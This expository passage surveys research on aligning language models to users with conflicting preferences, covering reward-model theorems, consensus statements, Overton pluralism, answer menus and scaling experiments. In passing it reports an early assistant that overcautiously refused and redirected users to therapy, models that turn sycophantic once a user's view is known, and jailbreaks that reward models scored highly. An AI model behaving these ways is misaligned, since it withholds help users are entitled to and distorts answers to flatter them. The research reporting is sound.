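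But the average is still one score for everybody. In the 70–30 split with gaps of 2.20, a perfect estimate of average utility would widen a's lead from 0.66 to 0.88 points. With k = 10, the odds against the minority's answer would rise from 760:1 to about 6,600:1. An accurate average can help a minority that cares much more than the majority, as in the Pell Grant example, but not one that merely wants something different.

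### An impossibility result for a single reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the harm to a minority into a theorem. They assume that a reward model computes a list of features for each answer and multiplies them by a list of learned weights. Training on everyone's comparisons gives one set of weights, and training on a single group gives another. They prove that

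distance between the two sets of weights ≥ ε(1 − s) / (4F)

Here s is the group's share of the population, F is the maximum length of the feature list, treated as a vector, and ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With only two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities, so in the 70–30 split it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the bound for the minority is 0.14/F. The actual distance is at least 1.43/F, about ten times the bound, so the theorem proves that a mismatch exists but gives little information about its size.

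A second theorem extends the mismatch to the assistant. An assistant trained on the pooled reward serves a group worse, by that group's own standards, than one trained for that group alone, and the minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It rules out a single assistant serving every group as well as the group's own assistant would, but not one serving them all tolerably.

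A larger network could learn better features than the fixed ones the theorem assumes, and this would repair some faults. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to fixed features can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers, because the same few weights have to fit all the comparisons. This can't happen if the model can set each answer's score independently. But even the best features of the prompt and the answer contain nothing about who is asking. The entropy argument covers any function of those features, so more capacity can't resolve disagreements between annotators.

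The experiments in *MaxMin-RLHF* varied the groups' shares of the data and not the size of the network. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, and trained a single reward model on their pooled comparisons:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
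| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of 2 to 1, the model already predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. But these groups were not complete opposites. If two groups judged the same pairs and always disagreed, an unconditioned model's accuracies for them would add up to 100%, as 90% and 10% do in the 70–30 split. With equal shares, these groups' accuracies add up to 137%, so they either agreed about many pairs or judged different ones.

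Another of their experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Four-fifths of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and were indifferent to length, and one-fifth wanted short reviews and were indifferent to tone. The assistant trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews that were too long. These preferences are compatible, although Chakraborty and colleagues offer the result as evidence for the theorem. An ideal unconditioned reward model would rank a short positive review above a long positive one, since the minority prefers it and the majority doesn't mind. Something other than conflicting preferences must have caused the failure, perhaps the minority's weak signal in the data, and a better reward model might have avoided it.

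Their remedy is to sort annotators into groups by their choices, train a reward model for each group, and then train one assistant to maximize the reward of whichever group is worst off. In the film-review experiment, the resulting assistant wrote short positive reviews. In the 70–30 split, no answer satisfies both groups. If each group values its favourite at 2.20 and the other answer at zero, and there is no drift penalty, the method can do no better than give each answer half the time. This is fairer to the minority, which would otherwise get its favourite 0.1% of the time, but the assistant now disappoints half of all users instead of 30%.

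### Predicting the split without knowing the person

An unconditioned model can still reflect the disagreement. The model that predicts 0.66 has a calibration error of zero, because *a* wins exactly as often as predicted, but its prediction is 24 percentage points too low for each member of the majority and 56 too high for each member of the minority.

A reward model can also represent the spread of opinion about a single answer. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model outputs a range of possible scores with a probability for each, instead of one number. They tested it on comparisons in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without including the criterion in the model's input. They then calculated the share of the variation in scores that the visible text accounts for. In one version of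 the method, this was 89% for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons, and 53% for one trained on both. The drop showed that the combined data had hidden context.

This is useful for safety. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, and a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the jailbreaks in the test. Ranking answers by the low end of their range of scores penalizes an answer that is excellent by one criterion and terrible by the other. With this method, the best version ranked the harmful answer higher for only 13% of the jailbreaks. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

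Under the same rule, Ana and Ben would both get whichever reply is least bad for the person who dislikes it. Their replies would be the same because the range of scores describes the population, not the person who sent the prompt. Lee and colleagues note in a footnote that the method captures uncertainty in the reward but does not personalize.

The way developers collect comparisons can hide even how much users disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that, with one comparison from each annotator, an indifferent population looks the same as one divided evenly between strong and opposite preferences, because both choose each answer half the time. Under some structural conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out which types of people there are and how common each type is. A developer could then learn that 70% of users are like Ana and 30% are like Ben, but would still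 have at most a 70% chance of guessing which type of user sent a given prompt. A noisy signal of the user's type would improve those odds and put the loss floor between 0.925 and 0.469 bits.

### The case for personal targets

If the shared target is the problem, one response is to stop using it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an "average user" whom no real person resembles. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets an assistant that is wrong for them on all three. Companies then deploy a model trained on a few thousand people's judgments to billions of users. Gârbacea cites Arrow's theorem (no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once) only as motivation, and concedes that its formal conditions don't carry over to reward models.

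The paper says that pooled training produces answers that half-satisfy everyone and that it suppresses minorities in favour of the majority, but these two descriptions are hard to reconcile. In the 70–30 split, only the suppression happens, because strong optimization turns a modest lead into near certainty and the majority gets just what it wants. Half-satisfying everyone requires an answer that lies between the two groups' tastes.

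One of the six objections Gârbacea answers, close to the case for scale, is that developers should improve reasoning and factual accuracy before they worry about personal taste. Gârbacea replies that the two don't compete, because adapting a capable model to a user takes few extra resources, and that an assistant pitched at the wrong level of expertise fails its user whatever its benchmark scores. The entropy argument supports this reply, because personal information reduces a part of the loss that better reasoning can't reduce. Better reasoning only reduces the part that depends on the model.

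Gârbacea gives two replies to the objection that present assistants are good enough for hundreds of millions of people. The first, that satisfied users have never tried the alternative, is weak because it could be used to dismiss any evidence of satisfaction. The second, that overall satisfaction hides the minorities, is sound for the same reason that a low average loss can hide a contested comparison. On cost, Gârbacea replies that small add-on modules can adapt a shared network to each user, and that a few examples per user already help. Some critics argue against training on preferences because they shift with mood and context. Gârbacea argues for modeling them more carefully instead, and treats tastes in style as fairly stable and tolerance for risk as dependent on the situation.

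The two remaining objections concern what happens if personalization works. An assistant that behaves differently for everyone is hard to audit, and one that has learned a person's weaknesses can exploit them. Gârbacea answers the first objection with "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and technical level vary with the user but factual accuracy and safety rules do not, and value-laden topics need extra safeguards. On manipulation, the paper argues that pushing everyone toward the majority's norms is also a kind of manipulation, and that transparency and user control can keep the risk manageable. The comparison seems strained, because a bland default doesn't exploit anyone's particular fears. The entropy argument can't settle this dispute, because it shows only that serving both sides of a contested comparison requires information about the user, not that a company should collect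 it.

Ana and Ben differ about length and tone, which Gârbacea would let an assistant personalize. But it is less clear that they need separate answers, because all the calculations for the 70–30 split assumed that users could choose only between a and b, without asking whether they would accept a third answer.

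## The case that a more capable model can find answers that suit several users at once

A reply to Ana and Ben's question could open with a two-sentence verdict and follow it with a long, gentle discussion of the novel and the savings. Ana could stop after the second sentence, and Ben could read on. But annotators can't vote for such a reply if nobody has drafted it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make the same point about preference data in general in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, where they note that people cannot select a viewpoint that none of the candidates express. Some labels that seem to show opposite tastes may therefore reflect only different faults in the two drafts.

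### How far better answers move the frontier

A diagram can show Ana's satisfaction on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 10, and Ben's on the vertical axis. Each reply a model can write is a point on the diagram. The frontier is the set of replies that the model can't improve for one user without making them worse for the other. A more capable model can write replies that a weaker one can't, so its frontier lies further up and to the right. The scores below are made up, with Ana's first in each pair.

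| | Best reply for Ana alone | Best reply for Ben alone | Best shared reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | (6, 1) | (1, 6) | (4, 4) |
| Stronger model | (10, 4) | (4, 10) | (8, 8) |

If annotators like Ana and Ben had compared only the weaker model's two one-sided replies, their labels would have contradicted each other. Both users would choose the stronger model's shared reply over either of those, so their disagreement about the one-sided replies no longer matters, even though their tastes haven't changed.

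Along the stronger model's frontier, raising one user's score still lowers the other's. Raising Ana's from 8 to 10 lowers Ben's from 8 to 4. Interference is the difference between a user's score with a shared model and with a model trained for that user alone. Here it is 2 points for each user, with either the weaker or the stronger model. A company could double its users' satisfaction by building a better model, yet they could still lose as many points by sharing it. The loss disappears only if a single reply is the best possible one for both users.

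A compromise can also be worse for both users than a random choice between their preferred replies. Suppose one reply scores 10 for the first user and 0 for the second, and another scores 0 for the first and 10 for the second. Tossing a coin between them gives each user 5 on average, so a compromise that scores 4 for each would leave both worse off.

Conflicts over refusals often arise because one user wants an answer and another wants the model to decline. A novelist asks for a graphic murder scene, and a teacher who is testing the assistant for her class sends the same prompt, hoping for a refusal. Better prose makes the scene more useful to the novelist, but it doesn't help the teacher and may make the response worse for her. A toned-down scene would probably disappoint both. Other disputes are easier to resolve. If annotators rejected an answer about household chemicals because it read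 like a recipe for poison gas, they might accept one that explained which products to keep apart, and so might the person who asked.

Even when a good compromise exists, training has to reward it. The standard method often will, because a high Borda count tends to go to an answer that no group strongly objects to, as Halpern and colleagues explain. But they also warn that near-identical drafts can change the result. In the earlier example with three answers, the frank-but-kind one had the highest count. If the drafts had included nine near-identical blunt answers instead of one, the frank-but-kind answer would have averaged 50.5% and each blunt answer 51%. A model that writes many versions of one reply can therefore keep the compromise from scoring highest.

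### Consensus statements

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested whether a model could write a statement that people who disagree would all endorse. They recruited 3,211 people in Britain and sorted them into 746 small groups. Each person wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model then wrote 16 candidate statements based on the group's paragraphs. A reward model predicted how far each person would agree with each candidate, given the question and that person's paragraph.

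To choose a candidate, the system combined the predictions u₁, …, uₙ for the group's n members into one number:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, W is the average score, and as α grows, W approaches the score of the least satisfied member. Suppose one statement scores 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and another scores 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The first has a higher average (5.0 against 4.8) but a lower minimum. In practice, the choice of α did not reliably change either average or minimum agreement. One explanation is that the candidate statements differed more in general quality than in whose views they favored, which would fit the hope that better writing can help everyone at once.

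Participants rated the chosen statements on a seven-point scale. Groups preferred them to statements from the same model without the extra training more than 70% of the time. In another test, participants preferred their favourite machine-written statement to their favourite opinion from the other members 65% of the time. However, those members had written to state their own views, not to win agreement.

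About half of the rounds began with people on both sides of the question. In 40.8% of these divided rounds, at least one of the main model's statements won unanimous support, meaning that every member at least somewhat agreed with it. This is good evidence that people who disagree over a yes-or-no proposal can still agree on a longer statement. But somewhat agreeing is a weak standard, and in the other 59% of divided rounds, none of the model's statements met it for every member.

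An example the researchers picked at random shows how a statement can obscure a disagreement. Two people thought speed limits were mostly fine, and a third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The model wrote that current limits were appropriate, and that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about fuel efficiency and pollution. This statement reflected the third person's reasons but contradicted their proposal.

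Bakker and colleagues also compared model sizes, in a test with 224 participants. The 70-billion-parameter system beat a 1.4-billion-parameter version 59.4% of the time (95% interval 54% to 65%). But the small model trained for agreement beat the large model without that training about 75% of the time. The training therefore mattered more than a fiftyfold difference in size, although the small model learned from data collected with the large one.

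The experiment's task is easier than the one an assistant faces with Ana and Ben, because the model was told what every member of the group thought. When the researchers left out some members' opinions, those members rated their agreement with the statement 0.47 points lower than the members whose opinions were included, but the two sets' quality ratings did not differ significantly. So the statements pleased people partly because the model had a user signal from each of them, not only because they were well written. The Habermas Machine (Tessler et al., 2024) also drafts group statements from the members' own opinions.

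### One answer that covers several views

An assistant can also describe the range of reasonable views instead of looking for one that everybody shares. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions considered acceptable in public debate. This suits a user who wants to understand a dispute or see her own position treated fairly.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of that range eight models covered. They asked 1,208 Americans to write opinions on questions about politics, values and personal life, with three questions for each person out of a pool of 60. Participants voted on one another's opinions, and an algorithm grouped people who voted alike. They also rated how well each model's answer represented their own perspective, from 1 to 5. An answer covers a group if its members give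 it an average of at least 4, and a model's score is

coverage = groups covered / all groups, averaged over the questions

A question about gun control produced six groups. An answer that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. If those two groups held 61% and 5% of the participants, its score weighted by group size would be 0.66.

The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, above the 0.169 that an answer covering just one group per question would average, but they still missed most groups. On the weighted measure, seven of the eight models scored below 0.524, which is what an answer satisfying only the largest group on each question would score. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may vary more within large groups, which would make it harder to reach an average of 4.

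These models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released far stronger ones. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because the models came from different developers and differed in more than size. Llama 3.3 scored higher than its successor, Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest unweighted score on the political questions but the lowest weighted score on the other questions.

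Developers can make answers cover more perspectives without using a larger model. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) had a language model summarize the perspectives of several smaller models that represented different communities, which improved coverage of values by up to 50.3%. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to produce a wider range of views in a single answer.

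A model could inflate its coverage by listing every opinion it can generate, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend also reporting validity, the share of the views in an answer that people hold or consider defensible. If people hold six views and an answer gives ten, five of which match, its coverage is 5/6 but its validity is 1/2.

An answer that includes several valid views needs room for each of them. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant shifts it toward longer responses, each combining material that the raw model would have spread over several answers. The extra length may be worth it for Ben, but Ana wanted two sentences, which at one sentence per view leaves room for two of the six positions on gun control. A more capable model could state the views more compactly, but past some point, covering more views means saying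 less about each.

Some users object to balance. A person who believes one side of a dispute is plainly wrong may resent a fair summary of it, and someone who asked for a decision may see a survey of opinions as evasion. Models with higher coverage on the political questions tended to be the ones that people in another study had judged more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but it suggests a possible problem, because readers may notice the view they dislike more than they notice that their own is included.

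Assistants may also cover fewer views once they learn what a user thinks. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke people's free-form comments into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer included. Answers included fewer claims once the user's belief was revealed, which made them less useful to anyone who wanted to see the whole dispute. The researchers attribute the drop to sycophancy.

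A user can also feel represented by an answer and still prefer a different one. Ana may agree that a long reply includes her view but wish it were shorter. So a perfect coverage score would not prove that users had stopped interfering with one another.

### Several answers and a choice

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated the score when a group counted as covered if any of the eight models' answers covered it. The score rose to 0.687, a large improvement on any single model. This is roughly what a user would get by choosing from eight answers, although nearly a third of the groups would still find none that represented them.

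Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, work out how good such a menu can be in theory. Their model writes k answers to a prompt and the user picks the best one. A rival model writes a single answer. The menu wins if the user likes at least one of its answers as much as the rival's. Cai and Zheng prove that for every k there is a way to write answers that wins with probability at least

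k / (k + 1)

against every possible rival, for a user drawn at random from the population. One answer guarantees 50%, two guarantee 67%, three guarantee 75% and nine guarantee 90%. They also prove that no method can guarantee more in general.

The proof uses symmetry. Suppose a model draws k answers for the menu and one extra answer, all from the same probabilities. By symmetry, the extra answer beats the rest with probability at most 1/(k + 1). Now imagine k + 1 players who each choose probabilities for drawing an answer and try to produce the user's favourite. Cai and Zheng show that this game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same probabilities and no one can gain by switching. A rival model is like a player who switches, so against a menu drawn from the equilibrium, its probability of winning is also at most 1/(k + 1).

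The guaranteed rate, k/(k + 1), doesn't depend on the size of the network, although a larger network may write better answers. Cai and Zheng improve the result through test-time scaling, which uses more computation on each request instead of training a larger model.

Ordinary training can make the extra answers useless. In the 70–30 split, the assistant that gave *a* 99.9% of the time would include *b* in only about 1% of its ten-answer menus. Cai and Zheng prove a similar failure for Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to win at least half of its comparisons against any other model. If most people prefer one answer, the trained model gives that answer every time, so even a menu of a hundred answers would contain no alternative.

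In a simple version of the 70–30 split, everyone always prefers their own group's answer, and the model offers a menu of two answers drawn independently. The strongest guarantee comes from drawing *a* about 60% of the time. The menu then lacks *b* in 37% of cases and *a* in 16%. A menu with one of each would always include everyone's preferred answer, but a model that chooses the answers together is harder to train and slower to run, so Cai and Zheng favour independent draws.

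The theorem holds however users rank the answers, even if their choices are partly random. But it assumes that whoever chooses from the menu can identify the user's favourite, and people may not want to read nine replies. If a model trained for menus of nine shows only three, the guarantee drops from 90% to 30%, whereas a model trained for menus of three would guarantee 75%. Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models, so how people would handle such menus is still unknown.

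A user may prefer something on the menu to the rival's answer and still think both are bad. And if the rival also offers a menu of the same size, drawn independently, the best guarantee goes back to 50%.

### Whether choosing from a menu is conditioning by another name

A model that offers Ana and Ben the same menu is still unconditioned, but the answer each ends up with depends on who they are, because each user's choice supplies the missing information. A choice between two answers can carry up to one bit, and identifying a user's group in the 70–30 split takes 0.88 bits on average, so a two-answer menu can be enough. A menu can therefore satisfy both users without contradicting the argument about the loss floor, which concerns what a model can do before it has any information about the user.

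One practical difference, though, is that Ana doesn't have to reveal her tastes in advance and the company doesn't have to store them, but she spends more time reading. This difference disappears if the company automates the choice. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small auxiliary model could use a user's features and past interactions to pick her answer. That would be conditioning in the ordinary sense, and so would recording Ana's choice and using it to write her next reply.

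Users can also choose among competing companies' models. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, study a theoretical market in which companies with their own interests decide how their models will converse, and each user then picks a company. They assume, roughly, that each user's interests are a weighted mix of the companies' interests in that user's actions. If companies can tailor their models to each user, competition leaves every user nearly as well off as a perfectly aligned model would if it had only the information all the companies share. If each company must offer everyone the same model, the market can settle into a state where no model reveals anything useful. A company may withhold a fact from everybody because it dislikes what some users would do with it. Stricter conditions rule this out, but without them, users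 can be much worse off choosing among models that are the same for everyone than among tailored ones.

Menus help less with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. An agent can ask Ana to choose between two flights before it books one. But it can't ask her about every small decision in a long task, because answering could take her as much effort as doing the work herself. When it acts without asking, it has to choose one option, and mentioning the alternatives in a report afterwards doesn't change what it did.

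If Ana and Ben share the result, even a model that knows both of them fully won't remove the conflict. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one target can be useful when a system must choose an action. An agent that books a holiday for them might find a place with both mountains and a beach, which a less capable agent would have missed. But if Ana can travel only in June and Ben only in September, no destination will suit them both.

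## What larger reward models did with conflicting preference data

Researchers have trained reward models of several sizes on conflicting comparisons, and the larger models generally handled the conflicts better. In the clearest cases, though, the conflicting labels belonged to different prompts, which a network can learn to tell apart. The two experiments closest to the question date from 2022 and 2023, so they reveal little about the accuracy of current reward models, but they can still help explain why larger models did better.

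### Helpful and harmless comparisons in one model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports work at the AI company Anthropic on two sets of comparisons that often reward opposite behaviour. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a language model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. For the harmlessness set, they tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, so that the reward model could learn to score such replies lower.

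The researchers trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 42,000 comparisons each. They varied the mixture in steps of 10%, from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. Models trained on only one set scored far below the accuracy of about 50% that guessing would give on the other, so they had learned something that was wrong for that set. For example, a model that has learned to prefer full answers to refusals will probably also prefer the full answer to a question about robbing a bank.

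When the training data included both kinds of comparison, larger models were more accurate on both, and their accuracy depended less on the proportions. The large models' average accuracy rose steeply as the second kind entered the mixture, then stayed fairly level. The small models' average accuracy rose more gradually, with a clear peak near the middle of the range of mixtures.

In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues used all the data and multiplied the loss on harmlessness comparisons by a weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one.

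Their explanation is that a reward model may first classify the request and then score the reply by the standard that fits it. Larger models would then be more robust because they are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. Suppose a network has room for only one feature, which detects whether a reply complies or refuses. It has to score compliance either up or down, so it will be wrong about either the reasonable requests or the harmful ones. With a second feature that detects harmful requests, it can score compliance up when a user asks for a bread recipe and down when a user asks for help with a robbery. The labels are compatible, but the smaller network can't fit them all because it can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

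Bai and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility, but another of their experiments supports it. They measured how far a network's internal activity on a prompt was from its typical activity on helpfulness prompts. This distance separated harmful prompts from helpfulness prompts better in larger networks, even though the method used no harmful examples. If the explanation is right, the interference in their mixing experiments came from competition for the model's limited capacity.

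The weighting experiment also gives a rough limit on how many targets could have been contradictory. The dataset had about twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones. Suppose some pairs of replies appeared in both sets with opposite labels, and annotators followed their set's standard 90% of the time. At a weight of 1, an ideal model would side with the helpfulness labels on those pairs. At a weight of 10, it would side with the harmlessness labels, and its accuracy on the helpfulness labels would drop from 90% to 10%, whatever its size. If the largest model was close to ideal, an overall drop of 1.5% would therefore mean that at most about 2% of the helpfulness test pairs were of this kind.

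This limit doesn't cover disagreements like the one between Ana and Ben. Both want a helpful answer, so both their labels would go into the helpfulness set, and changing the weight on harmlessness wouldn't change the balance between them. The experiment compared two standards for judging replies and did not separate the annotators who applied them.

An assistant could fail to handle both standards even when its reward model did. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the assistants recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Refusing is easy to learn, and because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply in each pair, the data included examples of what to avoid but few sophisticated responses to harmful requests. The researchers partly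 fixed this by training the assistant on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

Standards also rarely conflicted in the experiments. Large reward models trained on both the original comparisons and comparisons of summaries did as well on each kind as models trained on that kind alone.

### What preference training did to other skills

Training an assistant on preferences can also make it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call an alignment tax. Bai and colleagues tested language models before and after RLHF on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. The small models got worse. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. RLHF also generally lowered small models' scores on a test of Python programming and raised those of large models.

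The tax is interference between preference training and earlier skills, and the two again involve different inputs, such as requests for advice and trivia questions. The result is more encouraging than in the experiments where networks learned one language after another and size did little to prevent forgetting. This may be because learning to be a polite assistant changes a network less than learning a new language does.

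The data may have favoured the large models, however. Bai and colleagues point out that almost all the replies crowdworkers compared came from 52-billion-parameter models. The small models therefore learned from a reward model trained on few replies like their own, and that mismatch, rather than limited capacity, may explain some of their alignment tax.

### Five datasets and four model sizes

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, tested reward models of different sizes on a wider mixture of preference data. They combined Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with conversations from the OpenAssistant project (OASST1), answers written with the help of a web browser (WebGPT), and summaries. They drew about 40,000 training comparisons from each dataset, repeating examples from the smaller ones. The base models were Pythia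 with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and LLaMA2 with 7 and 13 billion.

For each dataset, they compared the model trained on the mixture with one of the same size trained on that dataset alone. Subtracting the second accuracy from the first gives the effect of mixing, in percentage points:

| Test data | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA2 7B | LLaMA2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −2.8 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
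| Harmlessness | −4.5 | −4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| OASST1 | −2.3 | +2.5 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| WebGPT | +0.3 | −0.5 | +4.9 | +4.9 |
| Summaries | −5.1 | −3.4 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| Average | −2.9 | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 |

According to Zeng and colleagues' 2024 abstract, larger models with enough capacity mitigate the negative effects of diverse preferences, while smaller ones struggle. The accuracies mostly support this. Mixing lowered harmlessness accuracy by less with each increase in model size, and at 7 billion parameters it no longer lowered average accuracy. Mixing also raised accuracy on three of the five datasets at that size, but this is weak evidence that it helps. The OASST1 test set has 957 pairs, so an accuracy of about 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the gain of 1.0 point could easily be chance. The gain on summaries was even smaller, and both gains became losses at 13 billion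 parameters.

The gain on WebGPT is too large to dismiss in this way. But WebGPT was also the smallest training set, with 17,106 comparisons, so a model trained on it alone could benefit most from extra data of any kind. The same weakness in the baseline made some of the gains in translation look better than they were. Without WebGPT, the average effect of mixing would be −0.4 points at 7 billion parameters and −1.1 at 13 billion.

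The change of model family is a more serious problem, because the Pythia and LLaMA2 models differ in their original training as well as in size. Mixing lowered the harmlessness result by 4.1 points in the largest Pythia model and by 2.1 in the smallest LLaMA2 one, the largest improvement from one model to the next. Doubling the size within the Pythia family halved the average decline from mixing, but going from 7 to 13 billion parameters within the LLaMA2 family slightly reduced the average benefit. Size probably helped, but these four models aren't enough to tell by how much.

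### Accuracy rose but calibration error did not fall

Zeng and colleagues also measured calibration error. They sorted each model's predictions into ten bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the proportion of correct predictions. Their results for the mixed-data models on the helpfulness and harmlessness tests look less favourable to scale than the abstract:

| Base model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
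|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.8% | 0.0177 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 66.6% | 0.0145 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 72.4% | 0.0284 |

An error of 0.0284 means the model's confidence was off by about 2.8 percentage points on average. This is small, but higher than for either of the smaller models. Across all five datasets, mixing added 1.8 points to the calibration error at 1.4 billion parameters and 2.9 points at 13 billion. The mixed-data model's error fell slightly between 7 and 13 billion parameters, from 5.7 to 5.6 points, which the researchers count in favour of larger models. But the error of the models trained on single datasets fell more, from 3.3 to 2.8 points, so the gap caused by mixing grew.

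An ideal unconditioned model has no calibration error, however much people disagree, so the extra error isn't a sign of contradictory targets. Zeng and colleagues attribute it to a training fault they call over-rewarding, in which a model puts the scores of two answers too far apart. Bai and colleagues had found a slight error in the opposite direction. Their reward models were very well calibrated when trained only on helpfulness data, but a little underconfident when trained on both sets.

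Changing the training method improved calibration more than increasing the model's size did. Zeng and colleagues' method reweights the five datasets in every batch, choosing the weights that make their combined gradient at the model's final layer as small as possible. This is meant to stop any one dataset from skewing the scores with its own peculiarities. At 7 billion parameters, the method halved the calibration error on helpfulness and harmlessness, from 0.0284 to 0.0143, and left accuracy almost unchanged. The researchers then used each reward model to select replies for training an assistant. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the assistant trained with the new reward model in 45% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 32%.

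Zeng and colleagues introduce their work with people who disagree about the same topic because of their experience, religion or culture, but their experiments use whole datasets in place of those people. A request to summarize a post is easy to distinguish from a question to answer with a web browser, so a larger network can learn a separate standard for each. The accuracy results therefore reflect both competition for capacity, which shrank, and the benefit of extra data. Annotators within a dataset may have disagreed about identical pairs, but the mixed model and the single-dataset model both learned from those disagreements, so the difference in their accuracy doesn't show how much the disagreements reduced it.

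### Where larger reward models stopped improving

A newer study, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), compared sizes within one model family and used far more data. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with more net votes. They then tested the models on other data.

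With more training, the largest model's loss fell steadily on tests with correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, and models of all sizes got better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws. On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon levelled off or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because people want different things from an answer. Some prefer concise replies and others long ones, so two people may disagree about which of two replies is more useful.

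A loss floor could explain why a loss stops falling, but not why it rises. The researchers found that the style of the answers was another cause. As the models grew and trained for longer, their scores depended less on length and formatting, but many of the people and AI judges who had labelled the test data still favoured long, heavily formatted answers. After a statistical correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human-labelled tests, though more training still didn't help. So part of the apparent limit came from a difference between the forum's voters and the test's annotators. That difference is neither competition for the model's capacity nor a contradiction in the training data, where the vote count gave each pair a single label.

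The training runs also contain a clearer example of a minority pattern that a model learns late. Voters usually preferred the longer answer. Early in training, the model picked the winner in 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won but in only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Its accuracy then rose slowly on the second group and stayed about the same on the first. The model could learn both patterns because the content of the answers could show when the shorter one was better. This fits Huang and colleagues' account of rare features.

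Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on about 800,000 preference comparisons from other sources. With the correction for style, the 7-billion-parameter model then predicted 66.8% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, and the 72-billion-parameter model predicted 68.9%. The same increase in size raised accuracy from 70.3% to 79.3% on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to knowledge questions. Increasing the model's size evidently helped less with predicting human choices than with identifying correct answers, although it's unclear from these scores whether the remaining errors on human choices come from disagreement between people, careless choices or something the model could still learn.

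Size had a similarly modest effect on PRISM, whose participants come from 75 countries. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on pooled comparisons, correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices of people it had not seen in training, about three percentage points more than a model of the same family with half a billion parameters. Participants had started their own conversations, so two people seldom judged the same pair of answers, and the gain doesn't show that the larger model had reconciled opposing choices.

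Two studies of personalized reward models also tested models without telling them anything about the user. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) asked Llama models to predict users' choices in contested pairs from PRISM. Accuracy was 51.7% at 3 billion parameters, 52.8% at 8 billion and 54.4% at 70 billion, compared with 50% for guessing. These low scores may not be due to disagreement between users, because the researchers had kept only pairs on which five AI judges disagreed strongly. That filter selects pairs that are hard for language models, whether or not people disagree about them.

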